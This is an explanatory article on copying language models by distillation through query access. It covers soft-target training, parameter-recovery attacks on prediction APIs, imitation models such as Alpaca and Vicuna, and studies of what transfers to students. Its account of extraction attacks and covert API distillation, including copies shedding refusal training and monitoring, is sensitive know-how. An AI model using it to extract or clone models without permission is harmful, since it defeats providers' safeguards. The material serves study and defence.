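# Copying AI models through ordinary query access: distillation and its limits

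## What query access is and what distillation means

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers developed the method to turn large, expensive models into small, cheap ones, and AI companies routinely use it on their own products. But anyone who can send text to a language model and save the replies can train a student on them, with or without the owner's permission.

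### What a query returns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 500-token reply is the result of 500 draws. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the model that determine the scores, and training adjusts them.

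Query access, or black-box access, means sending inputs to a model and reading the text it returns, either on a chat page or through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). The user sees the token chosen at each step, but the probabilities used to choose it stay on the provider's servers, along with the model's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an output). Some interfaces also return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for a few likely next tokens, which goes beyond plain query access.

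Many recent models also write out step-by-step working before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is valuable training material because it shows a way to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. Companies typically obscure the full trace from users, according to *Issue Brief* (2026), a paper on distillation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

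People who audit AI models sort access into tiers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) puts black-box access at the bottom. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as sampling probabilities or activations, and white-box access gives full access to the system, including its weights. "De facto white-box" access falls just short of this, because a user can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code and data about how the developer built the system. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for outside evaluators, AL1 to AL3, which pair black-, grey- and white-box access with increasing amounts of information about the model. Distillation is possible with black-box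 access and every tier above it.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Classical distillation needs the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which text alone doesn't provide. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observed that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers carry information. A good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far larger one than it gives to the photograph being a carrot. The ratios between these probabilities show how the model generalises, and a bare label ("car") omits them.

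They therefore trained the student on the teacher's whole distribution. To make the small probabilities count, they added a temperature $T$ to the softmax that converts each logit $z_i$ into a probability:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher $T$ flattens the distribution. Writing $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, both at the same raised temperature, training minimises the cross-entropy

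$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

which is smallest when the two distributions coincide. After training, the student goes back to $T=1$. Where the correct labels are available, a second term rewards the student for getting them right, and the soft term then needs a factor of $T^2$, because its gradients shrink as $1/T^2$.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. This comparison slightly favours distillation, because the 146-error network was trained without regularisation, the usual protection against memorising the training data. In another experiment, the researchers removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected a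 single offset for that class, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

### Training on the teacher's text

A language model produces a sequence, and each token depends on the ones before it. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, adapted the method to machine translation in two ways. Their word-level version applies the cross-entropy above at every position $j$ of a translation $\mathbf{t}$ of a source sentence $\mathbf{s}$, summing over every token $k$ in the vocabulary:

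$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}} = -\sum_j \sum_k q(t_j = k \mid \mathbf{s}, \mathbf{t}_{<j}) \log p(t_j = k \mid \mathbf{s}, \mathbf{t}_{<j})$$

This still requires the teacher's probabilities. The sequence-level version compares the two models on complete sentences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{\mathbf{t}} q(\mathbf{t} \mid \mathbf{s}) \log p(\mathbf{t} \mid \mathbf{s})$$

Here the sum runs over every possible translation, and nobody can compute it. Kim and Rush put a single sentence $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ in place of the whole distribution. They found it by beam search, a procedure that extends a handful of the most probable partial sentences in parallel and keeps the best. What remains is

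$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} \approx -\log p(\hat{\mathbf{y}} \mid \mathbf{s})$$

The formula no longer includes the teacher's probabilities. In practice, one trains a teacher, has it translate all the source sentences, and then trains the student on those translations as if people had written them.

An existing language model can be trained on a teacher's replies through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts and replies so that the model assigns the replies higher probability. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the de facto standard for distilling proprietary models. Alpaca, from 2023, is an early example. A student trained this way on another company's proprietary model is often called an imitation model. One weakness of the method is that the student trains only on the teacher's text. On-policy training addresses this by having the student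 generate its own text, which a teacher or some other judge then scores or corrects.

### What the text leaves out

Suppose a teacher model with a vocabulary of three tokens completes the sentence "The black bird on the fence is a" with probabilities of 0.60 for "crow", 0.39 for "raven" and 0.01 for "spoon". An untrained student model gives each token a probability of one third. At a temperature of 1, a training step changes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. If the target is the teacher's full distribution, these differences are about 0.27 for "crow", 0.06 for "raven" and −0.32 for "spoon". Query access provides only the word the teacher produced, so if that word is "crow", the target is 1 for "crow" and 0 for the other two tokens.

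| Token | Teacher's probability | Push from the full distribution | Push from one drawn "crow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| crow | 0.60 | +0.27 | +0.67 |
| raven | 0.39 | +0.06 | −0.33 |
| spoon | 0.01 | −0.32 | −0.33 |

The student learns in one step from the full distribution that "raven" is a reasonable answer and "spoon" is not. Training on the single draw pushes it away from both words equally.

Repeated draws fix this, because the average push converges on the third column, though the convergence is slow. After 100 draws, the copier's estimate for "raven" still has a standard error of about five percentage points, and there is a 37% chance that "spoon" has never appeared. The problem is much worse for real replies, which run to hundreds of tokens from a vocabulary of many thousands. Two replies to the same prompt soon diverge, and from then on the copier sees each context only once. One output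 can also represent very little of the distribution, as Kim and Rush found when they measured the teacher's top translation, which held on average 1.3% of the total probability for German–English and 2.3% for Thai–English.

Despite this small sample, students trained on the teacher's sentences did better than the word-level students on English to German, and about as well on Thai to English. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. These results may not fully carry over to API customers. The word-level students learned from human translations with the teacher's probabilities added, so the two groups differed in their text as well as their loss function. Beam search also picks out a highly probable sentence, whereas a customer usually gets a random draw. But the results do show that withholding probabilities doesn't prevent copying. Its main effect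 is probably that the student often needs far more data, because, as Hinton and colleagues point out, soft targets carry much more information per example.

### Three meanings of "stealing a model"

LawAI, a group that studies AI law, notes in a commentary that people discussing distillation often assume it is a form of theft. The confusion arises partly because people use "stealing a model" for acts that have little in common technically.

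The plainest way to copy a model is to steal its weights, for example by breaking into a company's servers or bribing an employee. The thief then has the model itself and can run or alter it at will. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, only unrestricted white-box access allows anyone to copy the weights directly.

Parameter recovery means working out the weights from the answers to queries. It goes back to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, the historical starting point for extraction through a prediction interface. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the start-up BigML were then offering services on which customers could train small predictive models and query them online. The services returned a confidence value along with each predicted class, and that turned out to give away a great deal. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers,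 computes its confidence from an input $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ features as

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta)}}$$

Rearranging gives $\ln\frac{f(\mathbf{x})}{1-f(\mathbf{x})} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta$, a linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns $\mathbf{w}$ and $\beta$. So $d+1$ random queries are enough to solve for the entire model.

Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for victims. Copying a digit classifier on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree on BigML required a different method and took 4,013 queries. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The obvious defence was to return only the class label, without confidence values. The researchers still matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs, although they needed up to 100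 times as many queries. They described their setting as black-box, but today's tiers would class access to confidence values as grey-box, and the label-only attack is closer to what "query access" now means.

This kind of extraction becomes much harder as models grow. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why queries alone can never identify the exact weights of a common class of networks. If all the weights going into one neuron are multiplied by a positive number and the weights coming out are divided by the same number, the network's behavior doesn't change. An attacker can at most recover a functionally equivalent network, one that gives the same output on every input. Jagielski and colleagues did this for two-layer networks, with access to very precise numerical outputs, and also proved that some networks would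 require a number of queries exponential in their width. Large language models have many more layers. Log-probabilities can still reveal details such as a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note.

Distillation through an API is behavioural copying. It trains a student model, which has its own weights and often a different design, to produce outputs closer to the teacher's. How close they need to be depends on what the copier wants. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish fidelity, which is agreement with the original on everything including its mistakes, from task accuracy, which is getting the right answers. Task accuracy is easier to achieve, and it is presumably what matters to a company that wants a good coding model and has no use for a rival's errors. Successful distillation does not show whether anyone could reconstruct the teacher's weights.

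### Permission and concealment

Laboratories distil their own models because small models cost less to run, respond faster and can fit on a phone. With full access to the teacher, they can train the student on its probabilities or activations, while an outsider has only the text it produces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude models, but describes distillation in general as "widely used and legitimate". Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, similarly called legitimate distillation "vital" in July 2026 while condemning "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

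The parties dispute whether the copier had permission and whether it hid what it was doing. Providers use the term "adversarial distillation" for systematic distillation without their consent. They also warn that the copy may acquire the original model's capabilities without the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks.

The Frontier Model Forum and the administration seem to differ on which distillation is acceptable. The Forum considers distillation authorised if it happens inside a company or under a permissive licence. Axios reads the administration as accepting distillation that is small-scale *or* authorised. If a start-up openly trained a small model on a competitor's replies, against the terms of service, the Forum would consider this unauthorised, but the administration would quite possibly accept it.

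*The distillation panic*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, rejects the phrase "distillation attack". It argues that the real offence is jailbreaking an API or disguising one's identity to get information the provider meant to withhold, and that the phrase will give a bad name to a technique that academics and small companies depend on. The essay also describes a case that is hard to classify. A developer uses a GPT model to generate training data for a small tool that converts PDFs into clean text, then uses the tool to produce a huge collection of documents and trains a new model on them from scratch. On the plain definition, the new model is a student of the PDF converter and at most an indirect student of GPT.

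## Training a student on a teacher's answers

To copy a model through its API, the copier chooses prompts, sends them to the teacher, filters the replies, fine-tunes a student on the rest, and evaluates the result. In 2023 a group at Stanford University did this for less than $600, and in their first comparison the student, Alpaca, seemed about as good as its teacher. Most of the research since then has been about whether such comparisons are reliable.

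### Alpaca step by step

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explain that they wanted a model academics could study, since the good instruction-following models of the time were closed. Their student was LLaMA 7B, a base model with seven billion parameters that Meta had recently released. It had learned to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training, but had not yet been trained to follow requests, so it might respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions.

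The teacher was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI offered through an API. The researchers started with 175 pairs of instructions and responses written by people. They showed text-davinci-003 examples from this set and had it write more pairs like them. According to *stanford alpaca*, the project's code page, requesting 20 instructions in each API call made the data much cheaper. This produced 52,000 different instructions with responses for less than $500, or under a cent per example.

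Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s (Nvidia's data-centre chips), which would have cost less than $100 to rent from most cloud providers. It used the same loss that Kim and Rush had used to train students on a teacher's translations.

Five students who worked on Alpaca compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. This is weak evidence that the two were equally good, because the margin of error for 179 comparisons is about seven percentage points in either direction and the students were judging their own model. The questions may also have been too easy. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of another imitation model, notes that the best chatbots could already answer them well, so people found it hard to tell the answers apart.

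Taori and colleagues acknowledged that Alpaca seemed to make things up even more than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though they said Dodoma had replaced it in 1974. They limited Alpaca to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited building competing models, and later took down the public demo because of its hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

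### Changing the data

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had worked out the method of generating prompts a few months earlier in *Self-Instruct*, using GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. Each of their prompts listed eight existing instructions, six by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 continued the list. It then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks, the researchers had it pick the label first and then write a matching input, because when it wrote the inputs first, nearly all of them could fit the same label, as when nearly all its sentences for a grammar-checking task were grammatical.

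Software filtered the new instructions, adding one to the pool only if it scored below 0.7 against every existing one on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. It also removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, and examples that gave different outputs for the same input. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples by hand and judged only 54% valid in every part.

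Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. Its score on a benchmark of 119 language tasks that it had not trained on rose from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. The teacher and the student were the same model, so the student can't have gained new knowledge from the teacher. Before the fine-tuning, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Afterwards it followed the instructions. Any imitation model built on a base model will improve in this way, and the improvement can easily be mistaken for ability that came from the teacher.

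The same paper also tests actual distillation in a small experiment. The researchers had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the outputs, then trained GPT-3 on the new versions. GPT-3 did 10% better in human ratings than when it was trained on its own outputs. Adding more of the original data barely helped after 16,000 instructions.

LMSYS, a group of academics from several universities, trained Vicuna on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, so it did not need to query ChatGPT itself. The conversations contained real users' questions and follow-ups, whereas Alpaca's examples were single exchanges. LMSYS removed inappropriate and low-quality samples, split long conversations into pieces, and computed the loss only on the chatbot's replies. Training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data cost about $300. OpenAI could not have prevented this by closing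 the group's API accounts, because the data was already on the web.

To evaluate Vicuna, LMSYS had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of other chatbots on 80 questions and score each answer out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693. The ratio, 92%, is the source of the well-known claim of "90%* ChatGPT quality", where the asterisk marks a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The figures justify that caveat. LLaMA 13B scored 513 out of 800 with no fine-tuning, so a student could get most of the way to 90% without training on a teacher's answers. Vicuna's own total also ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which chatbot GPT-4 compared it with. By June 2023, LMSYS was also ranking models by 42,000 user votes and a standard multiple-choice test (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023).

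### Chat ratings and benchmarks disagree

Results like Vicuna's persuaded many people in the technology industry that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, which became the best-known study of the subject. Seven of the eight researchers had previously helped build an imitation model called Koala.

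"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" distinguishes broad imitation, which tries to match the teacher on everything, from task-specific imitation, which tries to match it on one kind of task. For broad imitation, the researchers combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. For task-specific imitation, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia. They also had it summarise 200,000 passages from an existing summarisation dataset.

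The students were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion parameters). The researchers varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to see whether a larger student or a larger dataset made more difference.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the students with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Two identical models would score a little over 50% on this measure, because ties count in the student's favour. The researchers write that the quality of the answers surprised them at first.

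They then ran four standard benchmarks: Natural Questions, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Broad imitation didn't improve the students' scores on any of them, and the scores stayed level or fell as the amount of imitation data grew. A larger student did better on both the benchmarks and the ratings.

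The table compares the results for the two kinds of imitation. Its summarisation column gives the word overlap with reference summaries of news articles.

| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions (% correct) | News summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | task-specific | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
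| LLaMA 13B | task-specific | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

On factual questions, task-specific data closed nearly two thirds of the gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT, while broad data widened it. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one behaviour is far more feasible than copying a whole model. They argue that ChatGPT learned much more from its pre-training than LLaMA did, and that a fine-tuning set a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data can't make up the difference.

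The table supports this conclusion less firmly than it may seem to. Broad imitation helped LLaMA 7B with summaries almost as much as task-specific imitation did. Summarising mostly requires knowing what a summary looks like, and broad data apparently teaches that well enough. For the factual result, the researchers seeded their 6,000 questions with examples from the benchmark's validation set, so the student was trained on questions very like those in the test. It probably learned relatively few of the tested facts from 6,000 arbitrary ones. Much of the gain more likely came from getting better at producing short answers from facts LLaMA had already learned.

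The researchers point out other limits. ChatGPT may have seen some of the benchmark questions in training, which would exaggerate the gap. They used only supervised fine-tuning on data collected by simple methods, and more elaborate methods might do better. They also suspect that the conversational training data lowered the students' scores on benchmarks that expect short answers, so part of the drop on Natural Questions may reflect a change in style rather than a loss of knowledge.

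### Why the raters were misled

ChatGPT's style was easy to copy. Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely each model matched it by comparing the model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared a second set of ChatGPT answers with the first to estimate the highest similarity a model could reach.

| Measure | LLaMA 13B | Student, 20M tokens | Student, 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
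|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 150 million tokens, the student used lists in nearly the same places as ChatGPT and wrote answers of similar length. It had picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone by 20 million tokens, but it did not become accurate enough to justify that tone. When asked how one family of machine-learning algorithms (actor-critic) improves on an older one (REINFORCE), ChatGPT and the best student both wrote an opening paragraph, a numbered list and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct. The researchers marked the student's as completely inaccurate, but a reader unfamiliar with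 the subject would have had trouble telling which answer was better.

The crowd workers had no particular expertise, and the pay of around $15 an hour didn't encourage them to look things up. The researchers had also removed the programming prompts, because crowd workers couldn't judge the answers reliably. That was sensible, but it removed questions where a wrong answer would visibly fail when run. In a separate test, GPT-4's judgments followed the same trends as the humans', with only a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. That casts further doubt on the Vicuna score, which also came from GPT-4.

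Style isn't entirely separate from ability, however. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lippmann and Yang, which found that much of small students' performance gains from distillation come from reproducing the teacher's style, including its vocabulary and the way it structures a text. Structure therefore seems to help a model get answers right in some tasks.

### How a student can learn to invent

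Gudibande and colleagues also warn that training a weak student on a strong teacher's answers can make it less truthful. Suppose the teacher correctly names the town where a minor composer was born, but the composer never appeared in the student's earlier training data. Fine-tuning still trains the student to give that town a higher probability. The student can memorise this one fact, but it can also learn to answer any question about a birthplace confidently with a plausible town, which lowers the loss on thousands of training examples instead of one.

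Other researchers had made the same conjecture, and Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested it on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question in ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

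The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to repeat facts it already had. When training stopped at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had absorbed few of the unknown facts. They did little harm at that stage, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. When training continued for 50 passes, until the model had learned every example, its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula fits the results well:

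$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of examples in the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, the formula predicts about 40.6% accuracy when the model has learned only the known half, and about 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

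In the most extreme case, the training set consisted entirely of facts the model didn't know. After 50 passes through it, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had previously got right every time. A model trained for as long on facts it already knew well still got 98.4% of them right. The knowledge was presumably still in the first model's weights, but the model had stopped using it reliably.

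Later work suggests how this happens. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes one study in which models answered unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar examples had been answered in training. In another study, names a model had just learned became more probable even where they were irrelevant.

It is less clear how much this explains about imitation models. Gekhman and colleagues trained on short questions and answers about true facts from a database, whereas a teacher's long replies contain far more than facts. Most of the harm they found appeared only after many passes through the data. Gudibande and colleagues made just one pass, so their students' lower scores on Natural Questions may have had more to do with the conversational style. The practical advice for a copier is to stop training early and to leave out answers that the student couldn't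 have produced itself, though leaving them out is a problem for anyone copying a teacher because it can answer questions the student can't.

### When imitation transfers more than style

The 2023 results are dated. ChatGPT was the teacher, LLaMA was among the best open base models available, and the replies were whatever users had posted online. There are three main reasons to think a copier today could do better.

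A teacher's replies can include its reasoning as well as its answers. Microsoft's Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student from 2023, was trained on data that included GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. Microsoft reported that Orca did much better than Vicuna on reasoning tests. But Orca also trained on more data, with millions of examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the extra data.

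The student's base model matters even more. Gudibande and colleagues saw steady improvement as the base model grew from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and concluded that imitation is limited when there is a large gap between the base model and the target. They write that if two groups have equally good base models, either can easily copy the persona and behaviour of the other's product without paying for human-written training data. Their experiment doesn't show how much a strong student gains from a teacher, because a larger base model scores better with or without imitation. But their negative result applies to weak students, so it gives a company with a strong base model of its own little reason for reassurance or discouragement.

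The third reason is that a copier may need the student for only one task. A company's model for classifying complaints or summarising contracts doesn't have to match the teacher's general knowledge, and task-specific imitation worked in 2023 even with weak students.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) makes the distinction between knowledge and skill more precise by using an artificial world in which both could be controlled. A "fact" was a random table that assigned a digit to every pair of digits, so a model could learn it only by memorising it. A "skill" was the ability to work through a calculation with several branches, keeping one result in memory while computing another. Tang and Yang gave one teacher extra facts and another the extra skill, then distilled each into the same student. The student wrote its own text and was corrected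 using the teacher's probabilities.

The skill transferred well, but the facts mostly didn't. Averaged over four models, students solved 79% of problems whose structure was new to them, compared with under 1% for a control group. They correctly answered 13% of single questions about the new facts and 0.5% of problems that chained several of them.

The cause was largely the loss function. Tang and Yang had used the reverse KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that weights each token by the student's own probability $p$:

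$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The forward version swaps $p$ and $q$, so it weights each token by the teacher's probability instead. Switching to it restored much of the factual transfer. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 99% while the student gives it 0.1%. A training step on the forward divergence pushes the logit of the right answer up in proportion to 0.989. On the reverse divergence, the push is only about 0.011 because it is multiplied by the student's probability, so the student hardly learns the right answer.

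Tang and Yang's method needs the teacher's probabilities, which plain query access doesn't provide. But ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text estimates a cross-entropy that differs from the forward divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the student. So text can probably pass on facts in principle. The copier's difficulty is coverage, because a random fact reaches the student only if some reply states it, and the student may need to see it many times.

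*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) provides some evidence that a student can gain knowledge from a teacher's text even when the prompts are about something else. The researchers trained teachers on benchmark questions, then trained students on those teachers' replies to unrelated prompts. One student, Gemma-4B, improved from 29.29% to 35.86% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. The effect is small. Guessing would score 25%, and if the test was the 198-question version, which the percentages fit, the student gained 13 correct answers. Some students improved after training only on sequences of numbers, which is hard to explain as ordinary teaching of facts. A later section covers this kind of hidden transfer.

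### Measuring resemblance in 2026

Researchers have also looked for a stricter way to say how closely a student resembles its teacher. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, borrows one from cryptography. A referee secretly picks either the teacher or the student by tossing a coin, $b$. An adversary sends prompts to the chosen model, reads the replies and makes a guess, $b'$, about which model it is. The adversary's advantage is

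$$\text{Adv} = \left|\Pr[b' = b] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

which is 0 for pure guessing and 0.5 for an adversary that is always right. The student counts as indistinguishable from the teacher, up to a tolerance $\epsilon$, if no adversary in a given class has an advantage greater than $\epsilon$ when limited to $q$ queries and a computing budget $t$. The claim is "bounded" because it holds only for those limits, that class of adversaries and a stated set of prompts.

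Hasan tested two pairs of open models. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters was the teacher for a version with 0.5 billion, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion was the teacher for a version with 1 billion. The prompts came from templates in ten categories, including coding, summarisation and medical or legal questions that call for caution. Each student trained on 4,000 of its teacher's replies through LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Hasan used another 1,000 prompts for testing.

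Hasan measured similarity of meaning with sentence embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that software can compute how close two texts are. The adversaries were two small classifiers, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which were given a prompt and one reply and had to classify the reply as the teacher's or the student's. For Qwen, Hasan also used a judge, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which was given both replies and had to pick out the teacher's. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

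| Measure | Pair | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | Qwen | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Similarity of meaning | Llama | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| DistilBERT accuracy | Qwen | 77.8% | 59.8% |
| DistilBERT accuracy | Llama | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| RoBERTa accuracy | Qwen | 58.4% | 55.3% |
| RoBERTa accuracy | Llama | 65.7% | 49.9% |
| Judge's accuracy | Qwen | 65.8% | 58.1% |

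Distillation made the students harder to identify on every measure, although RoBERTa's results for Qwen varied too much between runs to be very informative. The differences the judge could still detect were clearest in prompts about style and formatting, prompts with typos or other noise, technical questions, and coding.

Qwen's similarity score rose from 0.788 to about 0.834 with the first 500 replies, roughly three fifths of the total gain from 4,000. Hasan also tried choosing the prompts on which teacher and student disagreed most, but found no consistent benefit over random selection that kept the mix of categories. For a copier who only wants resemblance, varying the prompts apparently matters more than choosing them for disagreement.

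These results don't establish that the students were indistinguishable by Hasan's own definition, which covers every adversary in a class. An experiment can try only a few, so the measured advantage is a lower bound. The adversaries in the study were also fairly weak. After distillation, the judge gave contradictory verdicts on almost half the prompts when the order of the two replies was reversed, and Hasan calculated its accuracy only from the rest.

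The classifiers also classified one reply at a time, whereas the formal game allows many queries to the same model. If DistilBERT's errors on the Qwen student were independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote over 101 replies would identify the model about 98% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, but a real investigator would have far more than one reply.

The study also didn't test the student's accuracy or knowledge, and its similarity scores can't substitute for such a test. "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" and "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" are nearly the same sentence, so an embedding would very likely put them close together, though only the first is true. In Jagielski and colleagues' terms, Hasan measured a kind of fidelity, which doesn't guarantee task accuracy. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes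 that, conversely, a student can perform well even when its predictions differ substantially from the teacher's.

The pairs were also easy cases for distillation. Each student came from the same family as its teacher, had already been trained to follow instructions, and closely resembled the teacher before distillation began. The test prompts came from the same templates as the training prompts. Someone copying a frontier model faces a much larger gap between student and teacher, and users who ask whatever they like. Testing whether such a copy has its teacher's abilities requires giving both models problems with checkable answers on subjects the training prompts didn't cover. Gudibande and colleagues' broad students failed this kind of test after crowd workers had approved of them.

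## Training a student on a teacher's reasoning

The imitation models of 2023 learned mostly from chat replies, and broad imitation didn't raise their benchmark scores. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models that it had trained on the written reasoning of a larger one. These students did well on tests with checkable answers. Even the smallest scored higher on competition mathematics than GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time.

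### What a worked solution adds

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, compare several models' solutions to a simple arithmetic problem. A plane has 12 rows of eight seats, and passengers may use only 3/4 of the seats in each row. How many seats stay empty? A student could train on the solution in either of two forms:

| Form | Text the student trains on |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 24 |
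| Worked solution | 12 × 8 = 96 seats in total. 8 × 3/4 = 6 seats used per row. 12 × 6 = 72 seats used. 96 − 72 = 24 seats empty. |

Many methods, including wrong ones, can give the same answer. Adding 12, 8 and the 4 from "3/4" also gives 24, so with only the answer to learn from, this example would reward a student for adding up numbers in the question. If the plane had ten rows, that shortcut would give 22 instead of the correct 20. Enough examples would rule out the shortcut, but a single worked solution shows which operations to perform and in what order.

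Writing out the steps also makes the task easier. A student trained on bare answers must produce "24" as soon as the question ends, so it has to do the whole calculation in the single run of the model that generates that token. A student that writes out its steps spreads the calculation over dozens of runs, and each one can use the results already written down. For a question $x$, a trace $\mathbf{r}$ and an answer $a$, the training loss is

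$$-\log p(\mathbf{r}, a \mid x) = -\sum_j \log p(r_j \mid x, \mathbf{r}_{<j}) \; - \; \log p(a \mid x, \mathbf{r})$$

The sum trains the student to write the reasoning token by token. The last term trains it to give the answer after the reasoning, which is easy after "96 − 72 =". If the training data contains only answers, the loss is $-\log p(a \mid x)$, and the student isn't trained on the steps in between.

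Errors accumulate over a long solution. A student that gets each of four steps right 95% of the time will get all four right only about 81% of the time. Reasoning models reduce this effect by checking their work. One of the models that Allouah and colleagues tested solved the seat problem, found a shortcut (taking a quarter of 96), worked through both methods and rechecked every multiplication. It was still summarising when it reached its length limit. This much checking is excessive for the seat problem, but checking can catch mistakes on harder problems, and a student can learn to do it from the traces.

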